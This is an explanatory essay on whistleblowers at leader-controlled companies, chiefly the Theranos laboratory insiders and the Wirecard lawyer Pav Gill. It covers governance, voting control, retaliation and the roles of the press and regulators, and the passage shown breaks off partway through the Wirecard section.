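# Whistleblowers at Companies Controlled by Their Leaders, from Theranos and Wirecard to AI Developers

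## What whistleblowers face when leaders control the company

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A company can usually handle a report about a colleague or supplier by having a manager or lawyer investigate and someone more senior decide what to do. A report about the company's leaders is harder to handle because the investigators would owe their jobs to the people they were investigating. Insiders faced this difficulty in several of the best-known corporate scandals of the past 25 years, and staff at AI developers have recently raised concerns about their own leaders.

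Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, is a simple example of the problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Holmes and the company in March 2018. The SEC (2018) alleged that Theranos's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu, and that the company used other manufacturers' machines and outside laboratories for the rest. From 2009 to 2016 Theranos had only two senior executives, Holmes and its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Balwani managed personnel and operations, Holmes dealt with the board, and they made the company's decisions together. If a laboratory worker had noticed the problem and complained through the laboratory's management, the complaint would have reached Balwani. To go around him, the worker would have had to complain to Holmes or to directors whom she had the votes to remove.

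### Channels, retaliation and short sellers

A report made through an internal channel stays inside the company and goes to a manager, the legal department, a hotline or the board, for example, while an external channel takes it to a regulator, legislature, court or journalist. A hotline answered by an outside contractor is still internal if the contractor passes every call to the company's lawyers.

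Retaliation is harm that a company or its leaders inflict on someone for having reported, such as dismissal, demotion, surveillance, a lawsuit, or blacklisting. Showing that the report was the reason is usually the hardest part in practice, since an employer can nearly always offer another reason, such as poor performance or a breach of confidentiality. The harm can also fall on other people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, also protects those who helped the whistleblower and colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it also covers people who have left the job in which they learned of the breach, which matters because many insiders speak only after they resign.

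Short sellers, who also appear often below, are not whistleblowers. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who sells a borrowed share at €100 and replaces it at €60 keeps €40, minus costs. Short sellers therefore have a reason to look for fraud that most shareholders lack, but the company can use that motive to dismiss their claims. Fortune (2020) described a small investor in Wirecard, a German payments company, who bought heavily in May 2020 although short sellers and Financial Times reporters had been warning that its finances did not add up. Markus Braun, the chief executive, had told him that the short sellers wanted to profit from the company, which was presumably true but had no bearing on whether the accounts were false.

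### Board, information and careers

Leader control here means a founder's or chief executive's power over who sits on the board, what information reaches it, and what happens to employees' careers. A leader can use any one of these powers to defeat a whistleblower's report.

A company's board formally outranks its chief executive. Theranos was a Delaware corporation, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), directors manage a corporation's business or direct its management. But the holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove any or all of the directors without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, according to a legal note on Mondaq; only shareholders can. So a board that believes a whistleblower can fire a controlling founder as chief executive, but she keeps her board seat and can then remove every director who voted against her. She can even replace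 the board before it fires her, as Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, said in MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?* The threat alone can deter a sympathetic director, who knows that if he acts on the report he may lose his seat, and with it his power to act.

One exception applies to companies that divide their directors into classes elected in different years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove those directors only for cause. With three equal classes, a controlling founder would need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

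Leaders can control what the board learns without holding any votes, because directors are part-time and learn about the company mainly from its managers. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers tell them. Enron, an American energy-trading company, for example, had more than 20,000 employees. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), its directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not make a practice of meeting without management present. Management supplied the briefing papers and received the draft minutes. Other employees had no regular way to reach a director, and if a warning did arrive, the directors would ask the same officers whether it was true.

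I would not want to lean too hard on this as an excuse for directors.

Leaders can filter what directors hear, but some directors also don't ask questions. Enron's Audit Committee offered the company's outside auditors a chance to speak without management in the room. The subcommittee concluded that the board had seen numerous signs of questionable practices over several years and had chosen to ignore them.

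A leader's power over careers affects both whistleblowers and the colleagues watching them. A dismissed employee loses a salary and, on the same day, access to the documents that could prove the case. Colleagues who might have confirmed the story see the dismissal and have a reason to keep quiet. At Theranos, Balwani held this power, and he was one of the two people a serious complaint would have concerned.

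### How a minority of shares becomes nearly all the votes

In a founder-controlled company, the founder holds enough votes to choose or remove the directors. A founder can hold those votes without owning most of the company. Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but section 212 of the Delaware Code lets a company's charter give some shares more, and a "majority" then means a majority of votes.

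Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 20 that carry 100 votes each, and other investors hold 80 that carry one vote each. The founder then has 2,000 of the 2,080 votes, or about 96%, even though the other investors own four fifths of the shares.

More generally, if a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, with v votes each, and all other shares have one vote each, the founder holds fv / (fv + 1 − f) of the votes. This is a majority when f is greater than 1 / (v + 1).

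| Votes per founder share | Founder's votes with 20% of the shares | Stake above which the founder has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 1.0% |

In 2013, Theranos created two classes of shares, one with 100 votes per share and the other with one. Critics saw this as a transfer of power to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes. According to MedCity News, the company replied that she already owned a controlling stake and that a majority of the shares held by independent investors had to approve the change. Even if this is right, the new shares mattered. A founder with 51 of 100 ordinary shares loses her majority as soon as the company sells two new ones to someone else, because 51 of 102 is half. If her shares carry 100 votes each and all others carry one, she keeps her majority until her stake falls to about 1%.

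### Control at Theranos, Wirecard, Enron and Boeing

Only Theranos fits the strict definition of a founder-controlled company. The SEC said Holmes had "almost complete voting control". Her board had included two former cabinet members, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, but they could not counterbalance her votes. Theranos moved them to an advisory board in October 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015). Holmes lost her voting control when she settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to convert her high-vote shares into ordinary ones.

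Braun became Wirecard's chief executive in 2002, three years after others founded it. Bloomberg (2020) put his holding at 7%, which made him the largest shareholder. Each share carried one vote, so the other owners could easily outvote him. The same 7% held in Theranos's high-vote shares would have carried 88% of the votes. Braun's stake gave him a strong personal interest in the share price because he had pledged shares as security for a €150 million loan. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026), the trial had established beyond doubt that the accounts were false, but Braun denied any involvement, and in December 2026 the Munich court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

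Kenneth Lay built Enron and chaired its board from 1986 until he resigned in 2002. He did not own the company, and the directors could have dismissed him, but they had few reasons to want to. His influence rested on trust, habit and money. Several directors were his close friends. The directors could recall only two occasions in many years when any of them had voted against the rest. In 2000 each of them received pay worth about $350,000, more than twice the national average for directors.

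Boeing, the American aircraft maker, differed most from Theranos in who controlled it. Its shares were spread among many investors, no founder was in charge, and the board could replace the chief executive.

The comparison includes three companies without a controlling founder because the job of chief executive itself brings power over information and careers. If insiders' reports failed in much the same way at Boeing and Theranos, voting control cannot fully explain the failures, and removing a founder's extra votes would not be enough to make internal reporting channels work. If the reports failed differently, the difference may help show what voting control adds. Comparing four companies cannot settle the question, because they also differ in industry, country and size.

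### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the cases comparable:

- **Channel:** whom did the insider tell, and in what order?
- **Response:** what did the recipient do with the report, and did the accused leader learn of it?
- **Retaliation:** what harm followed, and how good is the evidence that the report caused it?
- **Time to exposure:** how long did it take from the first report until the public learned of the wrongdoing?
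- **Decisive step:** which act was it without which the wrongdoing would probably not have come to light, or stopped, when it did?

People can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive, because that depends on a judgement about what would have happened without it. Accounts of heroic whistleblowers tend to merge three separate contributions. Someone has to supply evidence, which usually takes access to the company's documents or its daily work. Someone has to publish it, so that investors, customers or officials outside the company learn of it. And someone has to compel the company to answer, by subpoena, inspection or court order, because a company can deny even a well-sourced article.

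One person rarely does all of this. An insider has evidence but no power to demand more. A journalist can publish but cannot demand the company's records, and a regulator who can may see no reason to. The order of these steps also varies. At Enron, Sherron Watkins supplied evidence in a letter to Lay in August 2001, the press published damaging details of hidden dealings in October, and the Senate subcommittee issued more than 50 subpoenas the following February. Enron had already been bankrupt for two months by then, so the subpoenas helped investigators explain the collapse but could not have caused it.

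### The frauds that nobody exposed

Theranos, Wirecard and Enron are famous because their frauds came to light. Drawing conclusions only from such cases is selection on the outcome, because it leaves out frauds that nobody exposed.

Studying only exposed frauds can make whistleblowing look more effective than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that commit fraud, an insider reports it at 60, and 15 of those frauds come to light. Nobody reports the fraud at the other 40, but 5 of those come to light anyway. A historian who studies the 20 exposed frauds will find a whistleblower in 15 of them and may conclude that reporting usually works, although it failed at 45 of the 60 companies. Reporting raised the chance of exposure from one in eight to one in four, but the historian cannot work out either number from the exposed cases alone.

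Famous cases probably make internal channels look worse than they are, because when a manager takes a report seriously and stops the wrongdoing early, there may be no scandal, trial or book. A case history can trace how a particular report failed, for instance by showing that a company lawyer passed it to the executive accused in it. Estimating how often that happens requires data on many companies, and even those data mostly start from frauds that someone caught.

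## Theranos: laboratory staff, a newspaper and a federal inspection

Theranos promised fast, accurate and cheap tests from a few drops of fingertip blood, where other laboratories took whole tubes from a vein. It began selling them to the public through Walgreens pharmacies in autumn 2013. The company's own small analyser, the Edison, ran very few of the tests. The fullest official account is the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), in which the federal appeals court reviewed the criminal trials of Holmes and Balwani. Theranos ran most tests on other companies' machines, some of which it modified. When investors came for a demonstration, employees put them in a room with a Theranos device running a "null protocol", which tested nothing, and secretly ran some of their samples on other machines.

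### Why a failed quality control matters to a patient

Nobody knows the correct result for a patient's sample, so a laboratory checks its machine with a sample of known concentration. A technician runs this sample before the patients' samples, and the machine's reading should be close to the known concentration. If it isn't, there is little reason to trust the machine's results for patients.

Erika Cheung ran these checks at Theranos. She joined in October 2013, at 22, straight from the University of California, Berkeley. She later testified that the Edison failed about one control in four, across many different tests, and the prosecution produced documents confirming frequent failures.

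Staff sometimes got a machine to pass by removing data. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, a summary of the trial record, Cheung testified that Theranos often deleted two of six data points and had no standard rule for what counted as an outlier. Suppose a control sample has a true value of 30 and the machine gives readings of 29, 30, 30, 31, 45 and 47. The average is about 35, but without the last two readings it is 30, and the machine appears accurate. It can still read 45 when the true value is 30, and staff can't tell which readings of a patient's sample to discard because they don't know its true value.

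Under cross-examination by Holmes's lawyers, Cheung agreed that controls are not patient samples, that calibration is ordinary laboratory work, and that staff could not release a patient's result while a failure was unresolved. This safeguard is less reassuring when a machine fails a quarter of its checks, because a pass may then be partly luck. The trial judge compared the Edison to a model of toaster that keeps burning the bread: someone who has used several doesn't need to be an engineer to conclude that something is wrong with them.

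Theranos gave some patients wrong results. One testified that her Theranos test was positive for HIV, but that two later tests showed she did not have the virus. Another received incorrect results about her pregnancy.

Laboratories also have to pass proficiency testing, in which they analyse samples from an outside body and report the results. They are supposed to test these samples the same way they test patients' samples. Mark Pandori, who directed the Theranos laboratory for a time, testified that staff ran the proficiency samples on other companies' machines while running patients' samples on Theranos's own. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed enough to make him doubt the Edison. Regulators were therefore assessing machines that had not produced the results of patients tested on the Edison.

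### Complaints inside the company

Employees had raised problems long before Cheung arrived. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed the company, describes the early complaints in *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2006 the chief financial officer, Henry Mosley, learned that some demonstrations showed a prerecorded result when the device failed. He told Holmes that the company could not keep misleading investors, and she fired him.

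In 2008 the company's head of sales and its general counsel told a board member that Holmes was presenting inflated revenue forecasts. Four directors met, decided to replace her as chief executive, and called her in to tell her. She talked them out of it over about two hours, and within weeks she had dismissed both executives.

On Carreyrou's account, Holmes kept her job by persuading the directors rather than through voting control, since Theranos did not create its 100-vote shares until 2013. The directors had rightly decided to remove her but let her change their minds, and the two people who had warned them lost their jobs for it. If other executives were watching, they would have learned that even a successful appeal to the board could end badly for those who made it.

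Adam Rosendorff became laboratory director in 2013, which made him legally responsible for the accuracy of the results, but in practice he did not have enough power to stop the tests. He asked Holmes to postpone the public launch, and she went ahead. The Ninth Circuit recounted that he came to doubt the Theranos device in general and certain tests in particular. He also objected that management would not do proper proficiency testing, and felt pressure to explain away odd results when patients and doctors complained. He resigned in November 2014.

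Holmes later tried to use Rosendorff's responsibility for the laboratory against him. Her lawyers cross-examined him for nearly four and a half days and attacked his competence, and she argued on appeal that his failings had hidden the laboratory's problems from her. A laboratory director who objects to problems but stays in the job may later be blamed for them.

Cheung was much more junior and had strong reasons to keep quiet. El Comercio's *Erika Cheung, la joven que creció en la pobreza* describes how she grew up in a trailer park, sharing one bedroom with five relatives, and how the job offered a way to lift her family out of poverty. She raised her concerns with her superiors anyway. According to Expansión's *¿Quién es Erika Cheung?* (2026), the company's scientists agreed that they needed to stop and find the errors, but Holmes and Balwani wanted to know why nobody was processing the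 samples.

She eventually refused to run a patient's hepatitis C sample on an Edison because she doubted the chemicals were stable. When she took her concerns to Balwani, he challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question. She left around April 2014, after about six months.

Tyler Shultz, a young biologist who worked alongside her, was unusually well connected at Theranos because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on its board. On 11 April 2014 Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes and alleged that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality controls. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who ran the operations Shultz was complaining about.

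In his reply, which Carreyrou described in the Journal in 2016, Balwani belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science and said he had taken the time to answer only because of who Shultz's grandfather was. Shultz resigned the same day. As he was leaving the building, his mother phoned him in alarm. Holmes had just called George Shultz to warn that his grandson would lose if he pursued a vendetta against the company.

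### Why a grandfather on the board did not help

George Shultz listened when his grandson Tyler explained the problems to him at home, and Cheung once came along to support Tyler. Tyler later said his grandfather replied that the company could not convince him that Tyler was stupid, but it had convinced him that Tyler was wrong.

He had no good way to find out for himself. He was an economist and statesman who could not have judged control data, and the scientists who could explain it to him worked for Holmes. Most of the other directors were no better placed, because by then Holmes had filled the board largely with former cabinet members, senators and military officers. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board in 2013, testified at her trial that he had not known something as basic as the fact that Theranos was testing patients' samples on other companies' machines.

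Even if George Shultz had believed his grandson, Holmes's votes would have protected her position. But he could still have resigned, hired an independent laboratory expert or telephoned a regulator. Misplaced trust probably explains his inaction better than the share structure does.

Tyler Shultz's family connection may have hurt him more than it helped. It seems to have spared him a harsher response from Balwani, but it also gave Holmes a way to put pressure on him after he left.

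### An anonymous complaint and a reporter

Shultz had gone outside the company before he wrote to Holmes. At the end of March 2014 he emailed New York State's health department, which runs a proficiency-testing programme, under an alias and described what Theranos did with its samples. An official replied that this would be a form of cheating.

Shultz's complaint led to no visible action. Regulators had last inspected the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in December 2013, according to Fortune (2016), and did not return until autumn 2015. The alias protected him from his employer, but it may also have made his complaint easier to ignore, since an official who wanted documents or a sworn statement had no named person to ask.

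Carreyrou began work on the story in early 2015 after a tip from a pathologist who wrote a blog. He reached Rosendorff first and later Shultz and Cheung. Rosendorff knew the laboratory as a whole, Cheung had run the controls herself, and Shultz had kept his emails with Balwani. Their accounts supported one another, which matters a great deal to a newspaper that expects a lawsuit. It is much harder to dismiss several former employees as mistaken or vindictive than one, especially when they worked at different levels, describe the same failures and include someone with written evidence.

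### Lawyers, surveillance and a family's money

Theranos learned of Carreyrou's reporting months before he published and tried to find his sources. Its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company argued that they were disclosing trade secrets by describing the laboratory's problems. Theranos seems to have worried most that they would reveal that its machine did not work. The design of an analyser can be a real trade secret, but neither Shultz nor Cheung was passing designs to a competitor.

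In spring 2015 Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather's house, expecting to discuss a one-page confidentiality agreement. Two lawyers from the firm of the prominent litigator David Boies were waiting upstairs. They gave him papers for a restraining order and a letter accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and pressed him to admit that he had talked to the Journal. Over the following months they pushed him to sign a statement about his contacts with the newspaper, but he refused.

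In June, a man who had been sitting in a car outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a letter from the same firm, threatening to sue. The envelope had the address of a colleague's home on it. Cheung was staying there temporarily, and almost nobody knew. She concluded that someone had been following her. Shultz also came to believe that private investigators were watching him. The envelope is the best evidence of surveillance in either case, because it is hard to see how else the firm would have had the address.

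Theranos could hardly claim an unrelated motive, because its lawyers' letters concerned the disclosures themselves and it defended itself by asserting a right to protect its secrets. Holmes came close to conceding this in Cheung's case when she testified at her trial that she wished the company had treated Cheung differently and listened to her.

Shultz's parents paid his legal bills, which came to more than $400,000 according to the Journal's 2016 article. Theranos never sued him, but a person who receives a serious legal threat has to hire a lawyer whether or not the threat has merit. Theranos could pay its own lawyers with investors' money. Boies's firm had also accepted Theranos shares as payment for earlier work, so the lawyer writing the letters had a stake in the company's value. Boies later joined the company's board.

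A later American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of May 2016, would have helped the whistleblowers a little. It gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not extend to talking to a reporter, so it would have covered a letter to a regulator but not the conversations with Carreyrou.

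Theranos also put pressure on the newspaper. Boies sent the Journal long letters threatening legal action, and Holmes appealed directly to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the paper's parent company and had put about $125 million of his own money into Theranos. Murdoch declined to intervene. An owner with that much to lose could have intervened, and when Shultz and Cheung agreed to talk, they had no way of knowing whether he would.

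The Journal published Carreyrou's article on 15 October 2015. He reported that Theranos used its own machine for only a small fraction of its tests, and that employees doubted the machine's accuracy. The article appeared eighteen months after Shultz's email to Holmes, and more than seven years after the directors changed their minds about removing her.

### The order of the letter, the inspection and the article

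Cheung also wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Popular accounts often don't distinguish the effects of the article from those of the inspection. For example, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution credited both the Journal's articles and a regulatory audit with exposing the deception in 2015. Knowing which came first helps in judging what each contributed.

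The official inspection dates are misleading because both fall after the Journal's article, so a reader could easily assume that the article prompted the inspection. CMS identified the inspection, which it calls a survey, by the date 23 December 2015. FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* dated the on-site survey to 20 November.

In his book, Carreyrou gives a different order, with Cheung's letter in September 2015, two inspectors arriving a few days later, and a second visit in November to finish the inspection. Theranos said in its January 2016 response that the survey "began months ago", which fits September but could just about fit November too. The stronger reason to accept Carreyrou's order is that it goes against his interest, since a reporter who wanted the credit would have let people think that his article had prompted the inspection.

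| Date | Event | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Cheung writes to CMS, and inspectors arrive within days | Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* |
| 15 October 2015 | The Journal publishes its first article | The Wall Street Journal |
| 20 November 2015 | On-site survey | FDAnews |
| 23 December 2015 | Survey completed | CMS |
| 25 January 2016 | CMS notifies Theranos of its findings | CMS |

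Cheung's letter was probably only one of the reasons for the visit. CMS generally has laboratories inspected every two years, and the previous inspection had been in December 2013, so another was due by about the end of 2015. In a later letter, quoted in Dark Daily (2016), CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it was partly routine and partly a response to a complaint.

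The letter was still useful, because the routine inspection in 2013 had missed the problem. According to Carreyrou, Balwani had told staff to stay out of the inspector's sight by not going in or out of the room that housed the Edisons, and the inspector never saw the room. Someone who had worked there could tell CMS that the room existed and what to ask for.

### What the inspectors found

CMS wrote to Theranos on 25 January 2016 and gave it ten days to show that it had fixed the most serious problem. Inspectors had found five major deficiencies, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*: one in hematology (tests on blood cells and clotting), one in analytic systems, and three concerning the laboratory's director, technical supervisor and testing staff. They judged that the hematology deficiency put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to The Washington Post's *CMS*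 (2016), the agency uses that term when a laboratory's failings have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury, harm or death. Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had a major deficiency in hematology.

The tests at issue included prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. Doctors use it to set doses of blood thinners, and a wrong result can lead them to prescribe too much, which risks bleeding, or too little, which risks a clot.

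Theranos replied that the finding concerned one area, not the whole laboratory, and that the survey did not reflect the laboratory's current state. It was right on the first point. But the inspectors had also recorded quality-control failures on the Edison and the modified machines, the problem Cheung had complained about two years earlier.

On 18 March CMS rejected the company's proposed corrections and threatened to revoke its licence and ban its owners from the business for two years. G2 Intelligence's *Government Scrutiny of Theranos Increases* also reported a possible fine of $10,000 a day and a 147-page inspection report. CMS imposed the sanctions in July 2016. Theranos closed its laboratories that autumn and settled with the agency in April 2017, accepting a two-year ban and a $30,000 penalty. By then Shultz's parents had spent more than $390,000 on lawyers.

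The inspection also produced evidence that no insider had been able to get. Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director in March 2016, mainly to respond to CMS. He and his colleagues reviewed the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that every test reported from the machines might have affected a patient. Das told Holmes that the Edisons had apparently not worked from the beginning. She blamed the way the laboratory had run its controls rather than the device, an explanation he found unsatisfying.

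Theranos then voided every patient result the Edison had produced. Holmes later argued that the company had done so voluntarily, out of caution, and that the jury should not have heard about it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's implicit finding that the decision was not voluntary.

### Which step was decisive

Carreyrou has said that he could not have published without Rosendorff, Cheung and Shultz. Reporters have reasons to be generous to their sources, but the claim is easy to believe, because outsiders who suspected that the technology was too good to be true could not see the control data. Theranos was also a private company with no duty to publish accounts, and its shares did not trade on an exchange, so short sellers had little information and no practical way to bet against it.

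The insiders' evidence still had to reach someone who could use it. Rosendorff and Das both directed the same laboratory and told Holmes that its tests were unreliable, and in both cases she did not accept that the device was to blame. Rosendorff's objections stayed inside the company, the tests continued, and he left. Das sent his analysis to CMS, which was already threatening the company's licence, and Theranos withdrew the results. Das may also have had better data, but most of it already existed when Rosendorff and Cheung were complaining. The biggest difference was that Holmes could no longer overrule her laboratory director without answering to someone else.

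This is good evidence that the inspection stopped the testing. The Journal had no power to demand records or close a laboratory, and Theranos publicly denied the newspaper's reporting. If CMS had found nothing, the company might have survived the bad press for some time.

The argument is weaker for public exposure, because an agency may tell the public little about an inspection. Two weeks after CMS wrote to Theranos, KQED asked for the detailed findings behind "immediate jeopardy". A CMS spokesperson answered that the agency could release them only after approving the company's plan of correction. If a newspaper had not already been investigating, Theranos might have presented the inspection as a technical dispute and lost its licence fairly quietly. Investors would also have had less reason to ask whether Holmes had lied to them about matters unrelated to the laboratory.

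The article's effect on the inspection is also hard to judge. If Carreyrou's dates are right, the article cannot have prompted it. But the company was front-page news by the time the inspectors returned in November, and the officials deciding how severe to be in 2016 knew that people were watching. They might have accepted a weaker plan of correction from a little-known laboratory.

Cheung's letter and the inspection seem to have been decisive in ending the tests, and the Journal's article seems to be why the public learned of the fraud when it did. Both outcomes depended on former employees who had first complained internally. Those complaints stopped nothing, but they left a written record. Shultz's emails helped Carreyrou, and prosecutors used the warnings to show that Holmes and Balwani had known about the problems.

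### Verdicts, appeals and an award

A grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in 2018, and they stood trial separately. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy to defraud investors and three counts of wire fraud against particular investors. It could not agree on three other investor counts. It acquitted her of four counts concerning patients, and prosecutors had dropped a fifth during the trial. A different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients.

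Holmes's jury could have believed that the tests were inaccurate and still acquitted her of scheming to defraud patients, because that charge required an intent to cheat them. The evidence tied Balwani more directly to patients, linking him to the delivery of inaccurate results and the purchase of advertisements for the testing centres.

Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff, who reported problems in the laboratory, were worried about patients, but Holmes went to prison for lying to investors, and much of the proof concerned things outside the laboratory. She and Balwani had led investors to believe that the military was using the device in the field. She had put drug companies' logos on favourable reports that those companies had not authorised. The company projected a 2015 profit of $230 million but reported income of less than $2 million for that year to the tax authorities. The appeals court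 thought this evidence strong enough that any error in admitting Das's expert opinions was harmless. The whistleblowers drew attention to the company, and investigators with subpoenas then found other lies that laboratory staff could not have seen.

The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. He also ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution to investors and to two retailers, Safeway and Walgreens. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and restitution in February 2025 and later refused to rehear the case. Balwani petitioned the Supreme Court in 2026.

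Holmes was still in a Texas prison in late 2026. In March the judge had cut her sentence to 123 months after a retroactive change in the sentencing guidelines. Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* (2026) gave her release date as 22 February 2030. She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026). She has asked President Trump to commute her sentence, and the request was still pending in October, according to MEAWW's *Where is Elizabeth Holmes now?* (2026). She continues to deny wrongdoing.

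Whether Shultz will receive a whistleblower award is unresolved. One difficulty is that the SEC's award programme requires an SEC case with sanctions of more than $1 million, but Holmes's settlement with the SEC carried a penalty of only $500,000. The $452 million came from the criminal case, and the court ordered it paid to investors and retailers.

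## Wirecard: a company lawyer, the Financial Times and a regulator that sided with the company

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of 30 leading German companies, and in June 2020 it filed for insolvency after announcing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Unlike Theranos, Wirecard published audited accounts, a financial regulator supervised it, and short sellers could bet against it. In 2018 Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, came across forged documents. After the Financial Times (FT) reported on them, the German regulator, BaFin, filed a criminal complaint against journalists, more than a year before it filed one against Wirecard.

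### Revenue from partners and cash held by trustees

A company needs a licence to process card payments for merchants. Wirecard's bank held one for Europe, but Wirecard said it had none outside the EU and therefore relied on partner companies there. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body that works with national regulators, described the arrangement in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). According to the FT, the three largest partners in 2018 were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines.

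Suppose a partner charged merchants €100 in fees and kept €60. Wirecard would record the full €100 as its own revenue and the €60 as a cost, leaving a profit of €40. That €40 did not have to reach Wirecard's bank account. Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunds and penalties, and it backed this promise with money left in a trustee's escrow account. It counted that money as its own cash.

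If the merchants don't exist, a dishonest accountant can keep this going with two documents: a statement of fees from the partner and a letter from the trustee confirming the balance. Auditors like evidence from outside the company, but these documents are worthless if the partner and the trustee are part of the fraud, or if someone has forged them. Invented cash also piles up, because nobody can spend it. Wirecard's reported cash rose from €695 million at the end of 2014 to €2.7 billion at the end of 2018, some of which was presumably real.

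Prosecutors in Munich allege that Wirecard invented the partner business in this way. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's operations in Dubai, has largely confirmed their account. According to internal documents the FT obtained, the three partners supplied over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

The FT also alleged that Wirecard moved real money in circles, a practice accountants call round-tripping. For example, a company might pay €10 million to a friendly outside firm, supposedly for software, and the firm might then pay the €10 million to one of the company's subsidiaries, supposedly for services. The subsidiary's local auditor sees a contract, an invoice and money arriving in the bank. The group is no richer, but its sales have gone up by €10 million, and its profit has gone up by the same amount if it records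 the software as an asset. The FT reported that, in Singapore, about $37 million had moved in and out of Wirecard's subsidiaries and outside businesses through seven sets of suspicious transactions.

Wirecard's 2015 acquisition in India raised a similar suspicion on a larger scale. A Mauritius fund whose owners were unknown bought an Indian payments business for $37 million. Six weeks later, the fund sold it to Wirecard, along with a loss-making chain of currency kiosks, for $326 million. The FT suspected that some of the difference had come back to Wirecard disguised as trade.

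### Gill and the Singapore investigation

Gill joined Wirecard in September 2017 as its first in-house lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region. Within months, two employees came to him and accused colleagues of falsifying the accounts. He later gave up his anonymity and told the story to the FT, in an interview that the NZ Herald republished.

Wirecard responded well at first. It opened an investigation, codenamed Project Tiger, into a young finance manager in the region whom Gill described as Wirecard's third most important finance employee worldwide. Daniel Steinhoff, the deputy general counsel responsible for compliance, authorised investigators to copy the manager's mailbox, and Wirecard hired an outside law firm, Rajah & Tann, to examine the evidence. The investigators soon found that staff had been emailing themselves company logos and faking contracts and invoices. In a preliminary report,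 the law firm described evidence of serious forgery offences under Singapore law.

Wirecard's senior managers suspended no one, and Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, took over the investigation. Over the following months Gill's position became untenable, and in September 2018 the company told him to resign with a good reference or be dismissed. He felt he had neither the money nor the strength to fight, so he resigned. He took copies of some incriminating documents, he said, to protect himself.

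Someone reading only the paperwork might have found little wrong. A lawyer received a complaint and opened an investigation, head office approved the search, and an independent firm did the work. Even Marsalek's takeover could pass for the escalation of a serious matter to a member of the management board. He was responsible for the Asian business, so he was a natural choice to handle a problem in Singapore, but he also had the strongest reason to want the investigators to find nothing, since he would have had to answer for a fraud there. Many companies let a lawyer who has fallen out with management resign with a reference, and the confidentiality agreements Gill had signed were ordinary too.

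In March 2019 Wirecard announced that Rajah & Tann had finished its investigation and that the company would correct the errors it had found. The corrections changed Wirecard's 2017 revenue by €1.5 million, out of about €1.5 billion. Wirecard argued that such sums were immaterial, and in the narrow accounting sense they were. But an honest finance department has no reason to forge contracts, whatever their size. Dan McCrum, who led the FT's coverage, said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud* that many people had looked at the amounts when they should have looked at the practices.

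Wirecard's executives could take the investigation away from Gill without controlling a majority of votes. Braun, the chief executive, held only a small minority of the shares. Marsalek's job let him decide who investigated his own region, and Gill worked for the company Marsalek helped run.

### Earlier warnings to the press, the authorities and the auditor

Short sellers had suspected Wirecard for years before Gill arrived. One in Australia alerted McCrum to it in 2015, and a second told him the company was an accounting fraud. Others thought it was laundering money. They could compare Wirecard's published accounts with company registers around the world, but they could not see its contracts or bank statements. McCrum checked their claims and, that April, began a series of articles called *House of Wirecard*. He presented the accounts as a puzzle and avoided the word "fraud".

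In February 2016 a group calling itself Zatarra, which had never published research before, accused Wirecard of corruption, fraud and money laundering. McCrum linked to its dossier in a short blog post without asking the newspaper's lawyers. Wirecard's lawyers claimed the FT was now responsible for any libel in the dossier, and the threat stalled his reporting for more than a year. The company's publicists could also claim McCrum was either working with short sellers or had been fooled by them. In March 2016 BaFin opened an investigation into people suspected of using the dossier to manipulate Wirecard's share price, rather than into Wirecard itself.

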